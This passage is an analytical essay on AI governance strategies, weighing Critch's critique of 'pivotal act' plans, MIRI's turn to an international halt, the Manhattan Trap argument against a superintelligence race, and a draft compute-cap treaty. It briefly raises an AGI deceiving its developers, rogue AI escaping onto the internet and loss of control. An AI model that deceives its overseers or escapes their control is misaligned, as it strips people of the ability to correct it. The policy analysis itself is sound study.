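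The case for a pivotal act also depends on the chance of survival without it at the moment of decision. A planner who puts that chance at 50 per cent today might lower it to 10 per cent on learning that a reckless competitor was about to finish a dangerous system. Even an optimist therefore has some reason to want the option of a pivotal act. However, somebody has to build and hold that option for years beforehand, and Critch argues that this does harm by itself.

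### The cost of holding the intention

Critch's first post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), is about an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, which for him includes non-violent sabotage and threats. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured this. Most of the harm he describes would occur even if the institution never got the chance to act.

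Such an institution would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expects them to have trouble cooperating in good faith with outsiders, who would become reluctant to work with them. As the staff grew and changed, colleagues would also start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they ever controlled a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence. In the second post, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear such employees, since people willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might also violate their own employer's.

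Competitors would probably hear about the plan, if only from people who left. They would then race harder to avoid having someone else decide their future. They might also fear for their physical safety, because an attack on their equipment could go wrong and hurt them. Critch thinks both reactions would lead them to take more risks, which would raise the chance of the disaster the plan was meant to prevent.

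These are predictions, and Critch doesn't estimate how large the effects would be. We can, however, work out how large they would need to be to make the plan a bad one. Let *a* be the chance that the institution is ever able to act, and let *c* be the share of the baseline that its intention destroys. If failure again means ruin, holding the intention is worthwhile when:

*as* + (1 − *a*) × *b* × (1 − *c*) > *b*

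This is the same as:

*c* < *a*(*s* − *b*) / [(1 − *a*)*b*]

Consider a pessimist who puts the baseline at 10 per cent and the act's chance of success at 20 per cent, and an optimist who puts them at 50 and 60 per cent. Both think that the act would add 10 points if the institution got to attempt it. The table shows the largest cut in the baseline that each could accept:

| Chance of ever being able to act | Pessimist | Optimist |
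|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% |

If the institution has a 10 per cent chance of being able to act, the plan does more harm than good for the pessimist when the intention cuts the baseline chance of survival by more than about 11 per cent, and for the optimist when it cuts it by more than about 2 per cent. In both cases, that threshold is a loss of only about 1.1 percentage points. The intention lowers the chance of survival in all the futures where the institution never gets to act, and there are nine of those for each one where it does.

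Critch's objection is therefore very strong against small groups that are unlikely ever to build AGI first, but weaker against a leading developer. A pessimist who gives that developer an even chance of being able to act could lose the whole baseline in futures where the developer can't act and still break even. But competitors watch a leading developer most closely, so its intention to carry out a pivotal act would probably do the most harm.

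Another reader replied that the institution's attitude hardly matters. If the institution has an aligned AGI, it will ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI will talk it out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Competitors can foresee this, so the original plan shouldn't frighten them. This reply assumes that competitors will trust the institution to have aligned its AGI, which they are likely to doubt. It also doesn't help with hiring, mistrust or hurried decisions in the years before the AGI exists.

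### Does one actor have to do everything?

Critch agrees with much of the case for a pivotal act. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the first developer builds a safe AGI and the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first developer should therefore shut the others down, because the developer doesn't have to act alone. Before it reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

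This is logically correct, since the argument also needs the premise that nobody else will act in time. Several readers replied that supporters of pivotal acts are aware of this premise and believe it. One wrote that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that appealing to the United Nations doesn't help people who can't persuade it to care. So the disagreement is about how governments and other institutions respond to evidence.

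Another comment describes the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Unlimited ability of either kind would make the other unnecessary, but any realistic plan needs some of both, and more of one reduces the need for the other. This view is more useful than a simple choice between pivotal acts and regulation. For example, a developer that persuaded a few major governments to restrict its rivals might need a much weaker AI for the remaining work, and that AI would be easier to test.

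Other readers questioned a premise that Critch and Yudkowsky share. One suggested that the first safe AGI might protect people without shutting down other developers, by providing defences such as vaccines, deterring attackers or helping states reach agreements. It might also extend its lead peacefully. The same reader conceded that attack often has the advantage over defence, and that less cautious projects could overtake the leader while it spends time on safety. But if defence can keep up, the first premise of Yudkowsky's argument fails and nobody needs to stop every other developer.

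Critch thinks that humanity should develop ways to disable the hardware behind an AI that is out of control, such as one that has escaped onto the internet. But he objects to AGI developers planning to do this themselves, because the AGI they used might be deceiving them and other developers would see the preparations as a threat.

### Pivotal processes

In his second post, Critch distinguishes the change the world needs from how it comes about. A *pivotal process* brings about the same change as a pivotal act, but through many actors in separate steps. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a distributed network can physically shut down equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or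 installed parts of it.

Critch thinks the second route is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. It may also be easier, because it doesn't cause constant alarm about someone trying to change the whole world alone, and it doesn't require a staff who think like villains. He admits that the coordination problems are very difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the shutdown network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He added that the political processes that led to such a system could be frightening too. He said he had chosen his own extreme example to be frank about this, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's alternative was less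 frightening until Critch specified it in more detail.

Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work among many actors doesn't remove the coercion. A country that refused to let foreigners monitor its computers would face pressure from a coalition instead of from a company. But it matters who does the coercing. A coalition of governments can set rules in advance, answer to courts and voters, and change course if members withdraw their support, while a company acting alone in secret can do none of this. Yudkowsky's reply also doesn't address Critch's main concern, which was the fear and racing that a secret plan would cause. The complaint about vagueness applies to Yudkowsky as well, since he declines to name the acts he thinks might work.

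Readers who examined the immune system in detail found serious problems. One pointed out that it would have to tell rogue AI apart from ordinary hackers and intelligence agencies, and asked what would happen if it flagged a rogue AI in China or Russia. Another argued that imprecise detectors will either shut down far too much or miss a rogue AI, while precise ones will need regular updates to keep up with new AI systems, and each update gives an attacker another way in. These are objections to one illustration, which Critch had asked readers to accept for the sake of argument. But as another commenter observed, they leave the case for processes without a concrete example known to work.

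### Bensinger's defence of keeping acts on the table

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but opposed limiting the search to them. He expected something more local and act-like would be necessary, and he didn't want to rule out options when so few might work. He also worried that flaws would be harder to spot in a plan with many steps and participants, and that committees would slow it down until it failed.

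The concern about many steps is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on whether the steps have backups. If ten steps must all succeed and each has a 90 per cent chance, the process has about a 35 per cent chance of success. If each step has an equally good, independent backup, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. A process that involves many countries and companies may have such backups, whereas one developer acting alone probably has none.

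Bensinger also points out that a "safer" policy can mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster or one that is less likely to be followed by a disaster. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that faulty tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a developer that refuses to attempt a pivotal act avoids causing a catastrophe itself, but this doesn't help if someone else causes one a year later. This is a good reason to compare the whole outcome of each plan. It doesn't show that the pivotal act would have the better outcome, since Critch also considers the whole outcome, including the effects on competitors.

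Some sceptics object more generally that complex systems usually become safe through many modest protections and hardly ever through one dramatic act. Bensinger thinks this proves little, because some things change smoothly and others suddenly, and we can only learn which to expect from AI by looking closely at it. If the real choice is between a pivotal act and extinction, it doesn't matter how rare such acts have been. That is a fair answer to anyone who relies on the general pattern alone, but the pattern still gives us some reason to doubt a specific argument that we can't test, particularly an argument for taking an enormous risk.

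Each side thinks the other's approach is unlikely to be what saves the future. Bensinger put the chance that pivotal processes will save the future, if anything does, at about 2 to 5 per cent. The commenter who raised the point about variance gave the same range for planned pivotal acts.

Bensinger mainly asked that people be able to discuss pivotal acts without being treated as villains. He asked critics to suppose a 10 per cent chance that at least one act would turn out to be necessary. If a group also has a 10 per cent chance of being able to act and a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and can tell when the act is needed, its readiness adds 0.6 of a percentage point to the chance of survival. That is a small gain to weigh against the mistrust and racing that a standing plan could cause. Open discussion probably does much less harm than a standing plan and could reveal which acts are hopeless.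 It still carries some risk. Another commenter warned that if many people in AI safety advocate a pivotal act, governments and companies will be less willing to trust them.

### From a single act to an international halt

By 2025, and still in 2026, MIRI's researchers were arguing that states should build an "off switch" together. They rejected a US race to superintelligence, which is probably the closest a state could come to the kind of pivotal act Critch criticised.

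This is less of a reversal than it may appear, because Yudkowsky's essay already made an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. MIRI now wants governments to work towards something close to such a halt. The essay also gives a strong reason to prefer a halt. If a pivotal act requires an aligned AGI, and developers are nowhere near being able to align one, the act has almost no chance of success. A treaty could then be the better bet even if it would probably fail. For example, a planner who expected ruin otherwise would choose a treaty with a 5 per cent chance of success over a pivotal act with a 2 per cent chance.

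The later version of the essay on MIRI's website replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in its central passages but keeps the older phrase in others. The argument is much the same.

A halt that many governments agree to and enforce in stages would be a pivotal process in Critch's sense, so he and MIRI are closer on the method than they were in 2022. They may still differ over how much coercion a halt needs. Yudkowsky's version of a moratorium includes airstrikes on data centres that break the rules, which answers his question about what would happen to those who refuse.

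Leading AI companies have also moved towards joint action, at least in public. Critch wrote in 2022 that none of the successful developers seemed to support pivotal acts. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed in 2026, resembles his proposal that developers show outsiders the evidence and let them help. The pessimists can point to the White House's mostly unfavourable response.

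Some governments may still be tempted to seek a decisive lead in AI and use it to stop everyone else. Critch's objection applies to them too, probably with more force than to a company. Rival states that learn of such a plan can speed up their own research, and they may also be able to attack the project before it succeeds.

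## How single-endgame plans fail when their assumptions are wrong

A government that seeks a decisive lead in AI assumes that it can win the lead, that its rivals will neither copy nor attack the project, and that its engineers can control what they build. A campaign for a worldwide halt relies on different assumptions, but at least as many. Critics argue that a plan like this will probably fail, because it works only if all of its assumptions are true and some of them are uncertain. If even one is false, they argue, the plan's backers will have almost nothing of value to fall back on.

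### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose a campaign for a moratorium depends on five assumptions. The major governments must come to see advanced AI as a grave danger, agree on terms, be able to detect cheating, and keep the agreement going for decades. Researchers must then use the time to make AI safe. If each assumption is 80 per cent likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. With ten such assumptions, it falls to about 11 per cent.

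Yudkowsky thinks that arithmetic of this kind often misleads, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes his explanation. The correct method is to multiply conditional probabilities, which means judging each stage on the supposition that every earlier stage has gone well:

P(*A*<sub>1</sub> and … and *A*<sub>*n*</sub>) = P(*A*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*A*<sub>2</sub> | *A*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*A*<sub>*n*</sub> | *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

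Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who underestimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chances in the later contests by his original opinion of Trump, without imagining how that opinion would change if Trump did well in the earlier ones.

The same mistake is easy to make about a moratorium. Governments frightened enough to sign a treaty would probably also pay for inspectors and keep the treaty in force. If the first assumption is 80 per cent likely, and each of the others is 90 per cent likely once the earlier ones hold, the campaign has about a 52 per cent chance of success.

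Small errors in estimating each step also compound. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and slightly underestimating each one. If a planner gives each of five steps an 80 per cent chance when the true figure is 90, the plan appears to have a 33 per cent chance of success instead of 59. Planners may also count something as necessary when it has a substitute. If either satellites or inspectors could catch cheating, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of working, that step would have a 96 per cent chance of success.

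The post also warns of the opposite error, making something look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Suppose an advocate names ten routes to a moratorium and gives each a 10 per cent chance. These add up to 100 per cent, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is only 65 per cent. If all ten need the same reluctant president to agree, that chance may be barely more than 10 per cent.

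Without information about how the assumptions are connected, we can only set limits:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

If five assumptions each have an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from zero, if exactly one always fails, to 80 per cent, if they always all hold or all fail together. Yudkowsky's objection therefore shows that the exact figure of 33 per cent is unjustified, but a plan still can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely assumption is to hold. For example, an advocate who gives the United States and China a 30 per cent chance of ever agreeing to a treaty must give any plan that depends on one at most a 30 per cent chance of success.

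Whether the plan is worth backing also depends on what is left if it fails. Suppose the campaign is worth 100 if it succeeds and a robust strategy is worth 45 in any case. The table shows how likely the campaign must be to succeed to be the better choice:

| Value of a failed campaign | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 25 | 27% |
| 5 | 42% |
| −20 | 54% |

If a failed campaign is still worth 25, because it has trained inspectors and informed the public, even the original estimate of 33 per cent is high enough to justify backing it. If failure is worth only 5, the planner should back the campaign at 52 per cent but not at 33. If failure does damage, even 52 per cent is too low. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* warns that a failed moratorium may be much worse than none, because it could slow the most careful developers more than the others.

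### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Planners cannot judge these probabilities until they know what their plan assumes. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for identifying those assumptions, which they developed at RAND for the US Army. Like Robust Decision Making, the method starts from an existing plan, but it needs no computer model, so it is easier to apply to AI.

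The first step is to list the plan's assumptions and pick out the important ones, meaning those that would force significant changes to the plan if they were false. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside other countries' forces and had spent a lot of money preparing to do so. But its plan for future operations would have been much the same if it had to fight alone, so this assumption wasn't important. The plan did depend on the Army's long-range weapons being effective, an assumption its documents never stated.

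Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's plan, eight of them unstated. They expect the unstated ones to be the hardest to find but the most useful. They advise looking for places where the plan makes a real choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, because no army would choose the opposite. "We will stress offensive operations" reveals more, because it makes sense only if the world has certain features.

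The second step is to ask which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event, even an unlikely one, could make them false within the period the plan covers. People often rule out such events too quickly. For example, the Swiss watch industry produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity, and Japanese companies came to dominate the market.

The remaining steps produce three things for each vulnerable assumption. A *signpost* is an event that shows the assumption is weakening. A *shaping action* makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of someone who plans to drive to a dinner date in an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and asking in advance to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

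Applied to a moratorium campaign, the method might produce something like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models need large data centres that inspectors can find | Developers train strong models across many small sites | Track advanced chips from the factory | Build defences against systems trained in secret |
| The United States and China will accept limits if the other does | One of them rejects all verification | Have scientists from both countries test inspection methods | Pass safety rules that work in one country alone |
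| Negotiators have enough time | AI systems start to do most AI research | Agree on the main terms early | Draft a short emergency pause |

Hedging is the difficult part of betting on a single endgame. Each hedging action in the table takes money and attention away from the campaign. Most of these actions would be in a robust strategy anyway, so a planner who adds more of them is betting less on one endgame. Some hedges would also make a central assumption less likely to hold. If the United States prepared to race in case the treaty failed, China would have reason to doubt that the United States meant to keep the treaty.

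Planners using the method may also fail to find an assumption in time. Dewar describes working with a manufacturing company that took a continuing economic boom for granted in its plans. Its head of planning seemed taken aback when the consultants pointed this out in late 2000. He agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

### How three strategies trade places

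Two assumptions are important for almost any AI endgame: how soon transformative AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* maps how the choice between cooperative development, a bid for strategic advantage and a global moratorium changes with both. It uses a ten-point scale of difficulty. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough to make AI do what its developers intend. At levels 4 to 7, developers need techniques that are still experimental, such as tools that examine a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, they need fundamentally new approaches, or the problem has no solution. The table simplifies the map:

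| Difficulty of control | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions; strategic advantage is sometimes still in contention | Cooperative development |
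| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development |

Cooperation takes time because regulators have to learn and defensive technologies have to spread. With less time, a race looks more attractive if developers can control the AI systems they build, since the winner could use its systems to protect everyone else. If nobody can control them, it makes no difference who wins, and only a halt helps. If the timeline is long, an immediate halt isn't necessary even when control is very hard, because researchers may still find a safer way to build AI.

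No strategy is best everywhere on the map, which supports the charge that single-endgame plans are fragile. But the map summarizes its authors' judgement, not the output of a model or a set of data. It also assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the planner starts out roughly indifferent between them. The authors call this indifference unrealistic and use it only to isolate the effects of timing and difficulty. They think cooperation would be the easiest strategy to persuade governments to adopt, and a moratorium the hardest. Someone who thinks a race would lead to world war should still oppose one in the top left of the map, though less strongly than elsewhere.

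### A race that undermines itself

A plan's assumptions can also conflict, so that if one is true, another is less likely to be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is true of the assumptions behind a race to build *superintelligence*, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb.

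Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting two premises held by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. The first is that whichever state builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand this and care above all about their own survival. The argument for racing needs both premises, since losing would be tolerable if the first were false, and there would be no race if rivals didn't understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman then argue that the same premises make a race extremely dangerous at three stages.

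The first danger is war. An advantage can be decisive over a nuclear power only if it defeats that power's ability to retaliate. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, all of them unsatisfactory:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do, in which case it isn't racing.
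- The United States hides its progress, which is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centres and power supplies.
- China expects to have a good chance of winning, which means that the race is close and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal the project's results, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

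The second danger is that the winner loses control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but losing control of a system that can defeat the armies of great powers would be a catastrophe. They also argue that a decisive advantage would probably require capabilities to improve very quickly, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. Engineers would have the least time to adapt their safety methods during such rapid improvement.

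The third danger is that a successful race to defend democracy against China could end democracy in the United States. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. A project built in secret would also have given voters and courts little say over the system's design.

Suppose the race works out well only if the United States wins, nobody attacks, the system stays under control and its controllers don't abuse it. If each condition has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. But if a decisive advantage makes each of the last three only 50 per cent likely, the chance falls to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but a planner who treats the assumptions as independent could badly overestimate the chance of success in the same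 way. If superintelligence turns out not to give a decisive advantage, the dangers are smaller, but there is also less reason to race.

Many supporters of a race would accept that it is dangerous but reply that the United States has no better choice. Katzke and Futerman give a version of this argument themselves. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. But they should hold back if an agreement could bring the chance of China building it below 10 per cent, so the argument depends on how effective an agreement could be.

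Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could do this, because they see the situation as a *trust dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to race only if the other does. Their example gives both states 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. A state should then hold back if:

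10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

This is true whenever *q* is above about 11 per cent, so even weak verification might be enough. But the result is sensitive to the payoffs:

| Payoffs | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| As in the original example | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 8 | 33% |
| Being the only one not to race is worth −20 | 72% |
| Racing alone is worth 12 | No amount is enough |

Katzke and Futerman are right that a state needs less trust when mutual restraint is much better than a mutual race. But a state that fears being at its rival's mercy needs much more trust, and a state that cares above all about survival, as they assume, has reason to fear this. In the last row, a state values winning more than peace, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A defender of racing can say that the Chinese leadership has these preferences, and a Chinese strategist can say the same of Americans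 who talk about achieving military superiority.

Defenders of racing also object to comparing a national project with successful cooperation. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* gives their view that the alternative may instead be a reckless race between many companies and states. A single well-funded project could at least spend heavily on safety, and Congress could set limits on it in advance. This is a serious reply if cooperation has already failed, but a weaker reason not to attempt it, because starting a national project makes later cooperation much harder.

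The argument for restraint also depends on leaders being rational and well informed. Katzke and Futerman expect that a treaty would need little enforcement because neither side would want to break it. That expectation is wrong if leaders misjudge the danger or value dominance over safety. Their argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. They do not object in principle to the United States keeping a general lead in technology, so someone who wants that lead for economic reasons can accept their argument in full.

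### How often planners have to change their minds

Planners' beliefs about AI often turn out to be wrong or need large revisions. Planners disagree most openly about timing. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* allows for timelines from about three years to more than thirty. In 2026 the Centre for Future Generations still prepared for both a plateau and a takeoff, while the AI company employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research. These expectations can't all be right, and a plan built around one of them may need to change as soon as its backers revise their forecast.

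A smaller error in forecasting the wait can do more harm than a larger one. On the map, someone who expects control to be very hard and the wait to be 25 years should favour cooperation, but should favour a moratorium if the wait falls to eight. That change is manageable because governments can tighten the controls they already have. Someone who expects control to be easy and the wait to be four years will back a race. If the wait turns out to be 15 years, cooperation would have been better, but by then the race will have made cooperation much harder to achieve.

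MIRI has changed its whole strategy for reasons like these. In 2017 it began research into new foundations for AI that people could align. The unpublished part that most excited Nate Soares, then its executive director, aimed to avoid gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train nearly all modern AI. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. According to the same update, MIRI was regrouping and looking for plans that might still work.

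In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024), MIRI's chief executive, writes that MIRI switched to very different priorities in 2023. It kept some technical research, but expected to put policy and communications first, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon writes that MIRI did this because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and because the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers much more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's newsletter describes the second reason as MIRI becoming more hopeful about such agreements, "relatively speaking".

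MIRI realized it had been wrong about how promising its research was, and it came to think political action had a better chance than it had previously believed. Its new plan is also a concentrated bet, which depends on governments agreeing to something they have so far been unwilling to do.

But after the research failed, MIRI still had enough money in late 2020 not to need a winter fundraiser, and it still valued the theoretical work it had published. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal view called another research push, in 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing. It is reasonable to judge a bet separately from its result, because a bet with a one-in-three chance of success will usually fail even when it is worth making. But the employee's judgement is hard to check, since someone could defend almost any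 failed plan in this way.

Changing course was still difficult. The move into policy came six years after the research programme began. Some readers of Bourgon's post doubted that staff chosen for technical ability could do political work. One feared that MIRI would gain little influence but discourage others from technical research. These predictions aren't evidence of harm, but they show why staff hired and reputations built for one endgame may be less useful in another.

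MIRI's experience may make single-endgame bets look easier to abandon than they usually are. A small research group can see within a few years that its ideas aren't working and change strategy. A government that has started a race may not learn that it was mistaken until a rival attacks it or it loses control of an AI system.

### Robust strategies need a world model too

Defenders of single-endgame bets can reply that robust strategies also depend on assumptions. Somebody has to list the futures that a robust strategy should cover, and if the actual future isn't on the list, the strategy may fail in a way that nobody tested.

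Planners leave out important futures even when they are looking for threats. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers who meet in 1940 to imagine how a war might start. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea. Dewar also notes that the scenarios that consultants write for an organisation are rarely complete. Assumption-Based Planning produces more relevant scenarios by asking what would happen if each important assumption failed, but Dewar doesn't claim that these are complete.

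Leaving out a single possible future can change which plan ranks first. In the four-world example, common measures came first under maximin, with a worst result of 15 against 10 for each bet. Suppose the planner adds a fifth world in which the leading AI company tries to seize power and better security helps it hide this. If common measures score 5 there, the moratorium 60 and the monopoly 40, common measures fall from first place to last. The planner could have tested them in many variations of the first four worlds without discovering this.

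A bet on one endgame fails if its picture of the future is wrong, while a robust strategy can survive several wrong pictures as long as one of the futures it plans for is close to the truth. But the people who choose those futures often share a profession and a view of politics, so they may all miss the same possibility. They will also be overconfident, because they believe they have already allowed for surprises.

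Planners can also disagree about which futures to exclude, and each could then present a different strategy as robust. Someone convinced that advanced AI will be hard to control would exclude the two worlds in which control is easy. The moratorium's average score would then be 45, twice that of common measures, and its largest regret would be 5 points, compared with 50 for common measures. Someone convinced that control will be easy would exclude the other two worlds, and the moratorium would then have the lowest average score and the largest regret.

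## An international monopoly or moratorium as the single endgame

Governments have tried once before to put a dangerous new technology under a single international authority. In 1946 the United States proposed one for atomic energy, and the talks had effectively failed by the end of the year.

### The plan to control the atomic bomb

Bertrand Russell's 1945 plan to force other countries under a single atomic authority depended on how long the American monopoly on the bomb would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to catch up, while the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected it to take three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

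The US government tried persuasion instead. In March 1946 it published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which argued that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. States would run many of the same mines and plants for peaceful purposes, so an inspector would have to prove what a government intended. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any government running such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a state that seized those on its territory would not gain a large lead.

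Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and discuss inspection afterwards, keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet consent.

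Washington had assumed that the Soviet Union would give up its own bomb in return for a share in peaceful atomic energy. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained American designs. Baruch's plan would have required him to stop that programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. He could also expect to be outvoted in the authority that would run the plan. And the American monopoly did not last long enough to change his mind.

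The United States lost little by trying, because it kept its bombs, continued to build more and tested two in the Pacific during the talks. Doing so probably made its offer less convincing, and historians still disagree about how serious the offer was and whether a more modest one could have succeeded. Russell's version would have done far more harm if its assumptions had been wrong, because it included war. By 1955, when both sides had hydrogen bombs, Russell and Einstein were instead urging governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

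A partial regime came later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants but does not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 24 years after Baruch's speech. It now has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea withdrew and built them too.

The world has survived those four failures of the nuclear treaty, but it might not survive one failure of an AI treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside a treaty to that of a mass nuclear exchange. If that comparison is right, an AI treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear one would not be enough. But if a dangerous AI system is more like one additional nuclear state,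 a partial treaty would still be well worth having.

### A joint project with sole rights

An international monopoly on advanced AI would revive the main idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a monopoly, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, share the benefits among themselves and let companies keep building AI for narrow purposes. The proposal did not address whether states could be persuaded to agree.

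A monopoly of this kind includes a moratorium, so it needs the same inspections and controls on chips. Its members must also agree on who directs the project, what it builds and who may use the results. Unlike a simple halt, the monopoly offers them a share in the most advanced technology, which gives governments a reason to remain members.

The plan can work only if the project can control what it builds and its members would rather share the technology than try to own all of it. Members could verify the project's work fairly easily by placing their own researchers inside it. But those researchers would also learn how to build the systems that their governments had promised not to build at home.

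This makes a half-finished monopoly dangerous. Suppose a state working alone would be four years behind the leaders, but its researchers learn enough in the project to cut the gap to one year. If it then leaves, the others have three fewer years to respond. If a major power never joins, the project becomes another competitor in the race, perhaps the best funded.

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and an international body wouldn't either. A monopoly would reduce the pressure to hurry but would not by itself solve the technical problem. However, they suggest that governments might require a globally monitored AI project before they lift a moratorium. The two endgames could therefore come in sequence, and part of the dispute is whether the moratorium has to come first.

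### A treaty against superintelligence

People have been drafting AI treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and his colleagues, who work at MIRI, have written a much more detailed draft. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system:

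| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| Other training with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and must use approved methods |
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |

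These limits would prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need about four years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit but only about two weeks to pass the monitoring threshold, so inspectors would miss some smaller training runs.

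The draft also bans research into better training methods, a provision its authors admit is controversial. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, one H100 could do what 16 do today. Inspectors would then have to search for single chips, and eventually for ordinary home computers. A single discovery can also have a large effect. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

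Inspectors would find existing chips through sales records, power use, satellite images and visits. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s is usually large and hot enough to see from above. Verifying the research ban would be harder. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, following where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could track many of the most important people.

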